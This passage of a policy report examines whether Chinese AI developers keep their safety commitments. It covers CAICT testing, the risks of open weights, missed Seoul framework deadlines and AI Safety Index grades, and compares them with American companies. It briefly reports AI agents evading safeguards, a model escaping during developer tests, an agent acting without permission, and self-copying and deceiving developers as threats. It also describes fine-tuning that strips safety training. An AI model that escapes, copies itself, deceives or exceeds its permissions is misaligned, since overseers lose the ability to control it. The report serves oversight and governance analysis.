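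DeepSeek has been more direct about the problem, warning in a recent paper co-written by its founder, Liang Wenfeng, that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy". A late October headline in Concordia AI's newsletter, "Kimi curbs cyber offense", suggests that Moonshot has responded by limiting what its models will do. But new limits could not affect copies of Kimi K3 that people had already downloaded.

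Beijing's best-known public replies in September were to the American calls for a slowdown, not to these test results. Wang Lihong of the CAC gave a warning on 1 September that partly matches the report about Kimi K3 but better matches the July attack by OpenAI's agents.

### CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark

CAICT runs the main domestic testing programme for ordinary commercial models. According to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* in ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, companies register their products, CAICT evaluates them in June and July, and it then issues certificates and publicises the results.

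The 2026 tests have five categories. One covers the internal safety of AI systems, including models that write code, and another covers the platforms companies use to run AI. These tests can help a bank or hospital choose a supplier, but they are less useful for detecting loss of control, because a model can write secure code and still mislead the person supervising it.

The benchmark also gained a "frontier" dimension in 2025, but that label is not good evidence that CAICT tests whether people can keep control of a model. In the 2025 Commitments Framework, which CAICT led, the text on "frontier fields" is about misuse. In its January 2026 report, CAICT still only encouraged developers to explore autonomy tests, which look for hidden misbehaviour. It would have had little reason to present these tests as something to explore if it already ran them routinely. CAICT also acknowledges in the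 report's preface that defences for AI are at an exploratory stage and that AI is harder to test than traditional software.

The programme's design also makes bad results less likely to become public. A company that expects to fail doesn't have to register. CAICT needs companies to keep taking part, and it runs the alliance that many of them belong to. The certificates can show that individual products met CAICT's standard, but not how safe Chinese models are in general.

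### Why open weights matter

Developers can do less about problems found in these tests when a model's weights are public. If a tester finds that a hosted model evades its safeguards, the developer can restrict, repair or shut down the model for every user. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version and hope that people switch.

Safeguards are also easier to remove from an open-weight model. Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful training examples undid a model's safety training. An attacker can get the model to write these examples instead of collecting them. Researchers have also tried to remove dangerous knowledge from models, but others restored it by training on as few as ten unrelated examples. A company can even weaken safeguards by accident when it trains a model on harmless data for its own business.

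Someone with few skills can download a version that an expert has already modified. A developer therefore has to assess the most dangerous version that others could make, and should set lower thresholds than it would for a hosted model.

The most durable defence so far is to remove dangerous material from the data before training. A model that has never learned how to grow a virus is much harder to use for weapons advice, although a user can still supply the missing information. This defence is better suited to preventing misuse than loss of control, because deception can also arise from training that rewards a model for appearing to succeed, which filtering documents cannot prevent.

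Openness also has advantages for control. An outside researcher can examine an open model's internal workings as well as its answers, and might find signs of deception that a conversation would not reveal. Independent scientists can check a developer's claims without asking permission. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off without the developer's help. Open models can also help defenders, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July attack. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes the same trade-off, in which openness makes models more transparent but their modification and use harder to control.

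Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of the risks they examine in detail because they find no substantial evidence that releasing model weights makes it worse. They promise to add it if such evidence appears. Their red lines for suspending a release still include loss of control because they take those red lines from the main framework.

A good argument supports their position. If a model escaped during its developer's own tests, as OpenAI's did, it would make no difference whether the developer planned to publish the weights later. Outside inspection might also catch a dangerous tendency the developer missed.

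But a lack of evidence is a weak reason to set the question aside, because openness could make matters worse in some ways that don't depend on new research. An agent that tried to copy itself would normally have to steal its weights from a guarded server, but it could simply download them if they were public. And if a flaw made an open model ignore instructions to stop, every company using it would have to install the fix separately. Tse and colleagues similarly warn, about accidents, that a flaw in a widely used open model can cause failures in many products at once and that nobody can guarantee all their makers will adopt a fix.

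After a model is released, much of the remaining control lies with the websites where people find and download it, such as Hugging Face and ModelScope. These sites can check who is downloading a model, display warnings and remove dangerous versions. However, they can't control copies on private computers, and the modified models that users upload often lack the original developer's restrictions.

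## Have the companies kept their promises?

Z.AI, which signed the Seoul commitments as Zhipu AI, has broken at least one promise. It agreed to publish a safety framework by February 2025 but had not done so by June 2026. It is much harder to tell whether Chinese companies have kept the AI Safety Commitments they made at home. Eighteen companies described their own efforts in July 2025, but six months later CAICT still treated independent checks as future work. The domestic promises are also so loose that a company could keep most of them with little effort, or keep them conscientiously while telling the public almost nothing.

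### The AIIA's disclosures

According to CAICT's January 2026 report, 18 companies put 43 "typical practices" (典型实践) on the AIIA's website, covering the six commitments. These disclosures came seven months after the first companies signed. They included the structure of safety teams, risk management plans, safety baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response.

That is about 2.4 practices per company. If every company had given a separate example for each of its six promises, there would have been 108. Unless many practices covered several promises, the companies must have left many promises without an example. The phrase "typical practices" also suggests that companies chose which practices to show, and few would have chosen their weakest.

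The July disclosures do not show that 18 of the 22 signatories had complied. The count of 22 dates from January 2026, and some of those companies may have signed after the disclosures. The original list had only 17 names, so at least one of the 18 companies was not on it. A company can also describe a good practice without keeping the whole promise it illustrates.

None of the topics in CAICT's summary is specifically about loss of control. A safety baseline or a red-teaming exercise could cover it, but the company examples elsewhere in the report are mostly about other things:

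- China Mobile issued internal guidelines on AI risks in its infrastructure, in the services it provides and in how people use them.
- Alibaba set compliance requirements for personal information, content, model safety and intellectual property, which apply throughout a product's life.
- iFlytek audits the code of its model-training platform and tries to break into it.
- Tencent built a tool that checks 30 kinds of AI software component for security flaws.

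All four companies signed the AI Safety Commitments, in which they promised this kind of work. It should help keep out hackers and unlawful content. Only Alibaba's "model safety" requirements might include a check on whether a model obeys its operators, but CAICT doesn't explain what they contain.

CAICT's examples of testing models for deception all come from foreign organizations, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and Apollo Research. Its report was meant to promote Chinese industry practice, so CAICT would have had strong reason to mention a good test of this kind if a Chinese signatory had disclosed one. This suggests that the July disclosures contained little about models that resist control, but the evidence is only indirect, since CAICT may simply have picked the best-known research.

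The companies were describing their own work. Some also helped with the report, and CAICT thanks Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and China Mobile for their support. In July 2025 a CAICT announcement, reprinted by the Chinese cybersecurity news site Secrss, claimed that foreign colleagues "highly appreciated" what the companies had achieved under the commitments. That praise was given at a conference and can't replace an inspection, which CAICT was still only proposing in January 2026.

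CAICT could have started by comparing the companies' disclosures with its own test results. In the same month as the disclosures, it released evaluations of 15 models from three companies, including two from DeepSeek. ChinAI reports that CAICT's tests have found high risks in Chinese models, but that most of the published results are anonymous. Readers therefore usually can't compare a company's claims about its red-teaming with how its models performed.

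Anonymity is useful because some companies might leave CAICT's programme if it named those with embarrassing results. ChinAI rates the programme as the best of three Chinese evaluations for regular updates, partly because the AIIA gets companies to take part. CAICT could reduce the risk of losing them by giving a company a few months to fix a problem before naming it, as security researchers often do with software flaws.

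A single round of disclosures also cannot show change over time. If companies had to answer the same questions every year, readers could see whether any company had tightened, weakened or stopped mentioning its baseline.

### The missed Seoul deadline

The promise to publish a safety framework is much easier to check, because it had a deadline and required a public document. In October 2025, eight months after the deadline, AI Frontiers reported that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments. The latest check on Z.AI is in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI developers and is published by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Z.AI still had no published framework on 3 June 2026, the cutoff for the index's evidence, almost 16 months after the deadline.

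The evidence on MiniMax and 01.AI is older because the institute does not grade them. METR's index listed both among the companies without a published framework. Missing the deadline was more excusable for them than for Z.AI, since they signed only around the time it fell. But by October 2025 they had had eight months to write a framework, nearly as long as the original signatories were given.

Z.AI has done some of the work a framework would require. It announced outside testing for GLM-5.3 and helped write Concordia AI's guide for open-weight developers. The company could fulfil its Seoul promise with fairly little extra work by adopting the guide as its own policy, stating its own thresholds and naming the people who can stop a release.

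Without the missing document, outsiders also cannot check the more important promise to stop work on a model that is too dangerous, which SecurityWeek's *AI Companies Make Fresh Safety Promise at Seoul Summit* described as "pulling the plug". Until Z.AI publishes thresholds, nobody outside the company can tell whether one of its models has crossed them.

The Future of Life Institute also lists a signatory outside China, the French developer Mistral, as having no framework, and AI Frontiers called compliance around the world "patchy". Five of the seven Seoul signatories that the institute grades have published frameworks, and all five are American or belong to American companies.

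Like Z.AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba have not published safety frameworks. But they never signed the Seoul commitments, so they missed no deadline, and counting broken promises makes them look better than Z.AI. Companies that expect critics to judge them by such a count have a reason to promise less.

### Grades in the AI Safety Index

The July 2026 edition of the index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff collect public documents, benchmark results and news reports, and send each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then grade the areas they know best. They judge each company against fixed standards, without ranking it against the others, and each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

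The table compares the three Chinese companies with Anthropic, which came first, and Mistral, which came last.

| | Z.AI | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Anthropic | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model assessed | GLM-5 | Qwen3.5 | V3.2 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Large 3 |
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ | F |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | B- | F |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | B- | F |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ | F |
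| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | B | F |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | B+ | D- |
| Overall score, July 2026 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 2.66 | 0.33 |
| Overall score, December 2025 | 1.12 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 2.67 | Not graded |

All three Chinese companies did worse than in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). DeepSeek's score fell by more than half. The two editions are not strictly comparable, because the institute added indicators on serious incidents and military use, and a new expert joined the panel. The experts also graded DeepSeek on an older model, because the company released V4 after the institute had chosen which companies to include.

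A company that gets an F for risk assessment may still have kept its domestic promise to test models before release. The institute looks for public evidence that developers have tested whether their models can do dangerous things, such as help with cyberattacks or copy themselves. The AI Safety Commitments let a company choose other tests and keep the results private.

Chinese companies could fairly object that the index rewards publication, especially in forms familiar to Western readers. The institute admits that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. Its five indicators for voluntary cooperation cover a G7 reporting scheme, the European Union's code of practice, the Seoul commitments, its own survey and an international statement on superintelligence, but not the AIIA's commitments. A company could therefore describe its safety work in detail on the AIIA's website and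 gain no credit under them.

The experts gave companies without a safety framework some credit for signing relevant commitments. DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed the Seoul commitments, so their credit was probably for signing the Chinese ones. One expert dismissed such commitments as "generic and used only as a reference".

Comparing two of the grades provides a rough test of the objection. The grade for current harms depends partly on standard safety benchmarks, which outsiders can run even if the developer publishes nothing. Z.AI and Alibaba each received a C- in that category, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C and Meta a D-. On risk assessment, where the experts rely heavily on companies' own test reports, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C+ and the Chinese companies an F. Some of the gap is therefore probably due to differences in how much the companies publish.

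However, the same pattern would appear if Chinese companies did fewer tests for dangerous abilities. A lack of publication doesn't explain DeepSeek's poor score on current harms, since the institute found that DeepSeek's models performed significantly worse than most on the benchmarks. A language barrier or unfamiliar Chinese institutions can't explain the score of Mistral, which came last.

It is harder to fault the index for ignoring what Chinese law already requires. The institute gave its experts a summary of China's laws, standards and draft rules, and explained that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary promises because the government instructs them in other ways. One of the seven experts, Zeng Yi, knows the Chinese system well. The institute concluded that the ratings of all three Chinese companies largely reflected China's regulatory environment, so the law seems to have raised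 their grades.

The institute accuses these companies of "complete passivity" for leaving extreme risks entirely to the government. That is harsh on companies that obey demanding rules on content and data, but it is fairer on loss of control, where no binding Chinese rule sets a test.

The institute's views affect what it measures. For example, it gives credit for endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, but a company could reject that policy and still test its models carefully. This indicator favours Z.AI because its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the call, while no corporate leader at the other eight companies did. Z.AI has yet to publish the limits it promised in Seoul.

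Z.AI was also the only Chinese company to answer the survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond, and neither did xAI or Mistral. The survey let companies describe unpublished work, so those that did not answer are partly responsible for the gaps in the evidence.

### The six commitments at DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI

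The next table compares each of the AI Safety Commitments with evidence from the index, CAICT's report, and the companies' later tests and publications. The companies' entries on the AIIA's website may fill some of the gaps in this evidence.

| Commitment | What would show compliance | DeepSeek | Alibaba | Z.AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I. Organisation and baselines | A named safety leader, a team that can delay a launch, a written baseline | No published governance structure; baseline unknown | Safety work by both the Qwen model team and the company's security team; compliance requirements in four areas; power to delay a launch unknown | A dedicated safety team; no published governance structure; baseline unknown |
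| II. Testing | Dated results, methods and a pass mark for each release | Internal tests for frontier risks, according to one unnamed source; results unknown | Little public evidence of tests for dangerous abilities; pass mark unknown | Outside testing announced for GLM-5.3; pass mark unknown |
| III. Data security | An audit of training data and access controls | Unknown | Requirements on personal information; enforcement unknown | Unknown |
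| IV. Infrastructure security | Results of simulated break-ins and emergency drills | Unknown | A good response to one incident involving an agent; drills unknown | Some systems for responding to incidents; drills unknown |
| V. Transparency | A clear account of safety measures, abilities, limits and risks | No detailed description of how V3.2 should behave | More open than its Chinese peers about models' tendency to misbehave; no detailed description for Qwen3.5 | More transparent overall than its Chinese peers; no detailed description for GLM-5 |
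| VI. Safety research | Published findings on the risks of new applications such as agents | A paper warning that agents can be "untrustworthy" | Some findings on misbehaviour; how systematic they are is unknown | Contributions to a risk guide for open-weight models; some safety research built into products |

Nothing in the table proves that any of the three companies broke a domestic commitment, mainly because words such as "realistic" and "appropriate" make several of the promises almost impossible to break. A critic could argue that a company's measures were poor, but would struggle to show that they broke the promise.

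The testing commitment is firmer, but if a company released a model without any red-teaming, the public would probably learn of it only from an employee. Judging by the index, employees have little protection. Of the nine companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy. The experts also criticised Alibaba for retaliating against someone who reported a sexual assault. That case may deter employees from reporting that a safety test never took place.

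A company may also have kept its promise without saying so publicly. South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* reports that DeepSeek tested its models internally for these risks. The newspaper adds that, unlike American companies, Chinese companies do not publish the results of such evaluations. If the report is right, DeepSeek tested for more than the commitment required. However, the report relies on one unnamed person and gives no information about the quality of the tests.

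DeepSeek paid Concordia AI to assess DeepSeek V4 Pro. This assessment is better evidence because the evaluator is named and published its findings. But it appeared in November 2026 and covers a model whose label, 0813, suggests an August version. It therefore doesn't show that DeepSeek tested that version before release, which the company had promised to do.

Developers have some good reasons for keeping test results private. A detailed account of how testers got a model to help with a biological weapon could be useful to a terrorist. But a company could safely publish the date of a test, the name of the evaluator, the dangers covered and whether the model passed. A company that tested its models thoroughly but published nothing about safety would keep the second commitment but break the fifth, on transparency, under which companies promise to disclose their safety measures.

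The index records an incident in which one of Alibaba's AI systems acted without permission, the kind of behaviour that worries people about agents. The experts thought Alibaba "properly addressed" it. The incident did not break a promise, because the signatories never promised that their agents would always stay within their permissions. Alibaba could still honour the sixth commitment, on research, by publishing a full account of what happened and what it changed afterwards.

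### The record of American companies

American developers publish much more. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all have safety frameworks, and the first three also describe their tests for dangerous abilities in some detail. They are acting partly in response to regulation. The Future of Life Institute notes that all five published and updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe.

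Some of these laws deal directly with loss of control. California's frontier AI law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, and New York's gives them 72 hours. In both states, such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. China's incident-reporting rules normally cover only actual harm, so an American developer could be legally required to report an attempted deception that a Chinese developer could keep to itself.

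The record on purely voluntary promises is less impressive. In 2023 a group of leading AI companies made safety commitments to the Biden administration. According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the companies intended to keep them until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored how well companies had done, and some scored 0% on one of the commitments.

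Wang and colleagues blame part of the problem on the design of the commitments. They argue that companies should explain, without being asked, how they are meeting each promise, and that outsiders should be able to verify the explanation. They also criticise vague commitments. By these standards, the AIIA did well to collect disclosures from 18 companies on one website, where outsiders can start instead of searching through each company's blog posts and technical papers. But the AIIA's scheme lacks the verification that Wang and colleagues want, and its promises are at least as vague as the ones they criticise.

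The best-known American safety promises have also become weaker. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a red line. Anthropic, for example, replaced a promise to pause with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors do. One of the institute's experts said this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

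The Seoul commitments allow a company to rewrite a promise if it publicly explains why, which is different from secretly breaking one. But a limit does little good if a company removes it as soon as it becomes inconvenient. Anyone who relied on Anthropic's original pledge is now less protected, whether or not the company followed the procedure.

Outsiders could see this retreat only because Anthropic had published the earlier version. If Alibaba or DeepSeek relaxed an internal baseline, nobody outside the company would know. Even a weak published framework is therefore useful, so Z.AI's failure to produce one is more than a missed formality.

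Having a framework doesn't guarantee good practice. xAI has one, but the institute found no procedure linking its thresholds to decisions about releasing a model. xAI's overall score of 0.65 was lower than those of Z.AI and Alibaba, which have no framework. OpenAI's leaders can overrule the company's safety advisory group. Few of the published thresholds are numerical, so it is often unclear what evidence would require a company to act.

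American companies have not solved the problem of verification either. Anthropic and Meta told the institute that they had put most of their frameworks' policies into practice, but these claims are self-reported, like the AIIA's disclosures. Almost none of the nine companies obtains a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI uses outside testers, but it disclosed that they finished only after many of its staff had been using the model for some time. An Illinois law requires independent audits, which could eventually give the public more reliable evidence than the companies' own reports.

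American companies do have a channel for warning each other about dangerous models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The forum reported in February 2026 that members had exchanged such information, but it did not describe the incidents or name the companies involved.

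CAICT complains in its January 2026 report that Chinese companies have no comparable system. Information about vulnerabilities, past cases and defences is scattered among them, so a company that runs into a problem usually can't learn from others that have already dealt with it. CAICT is building a database of AI vulnerabilities where security companies and independent hackers can submit the flaws they find. CAICT does not mention a way for a developer to warn its competitors that a model has deceived its testers.
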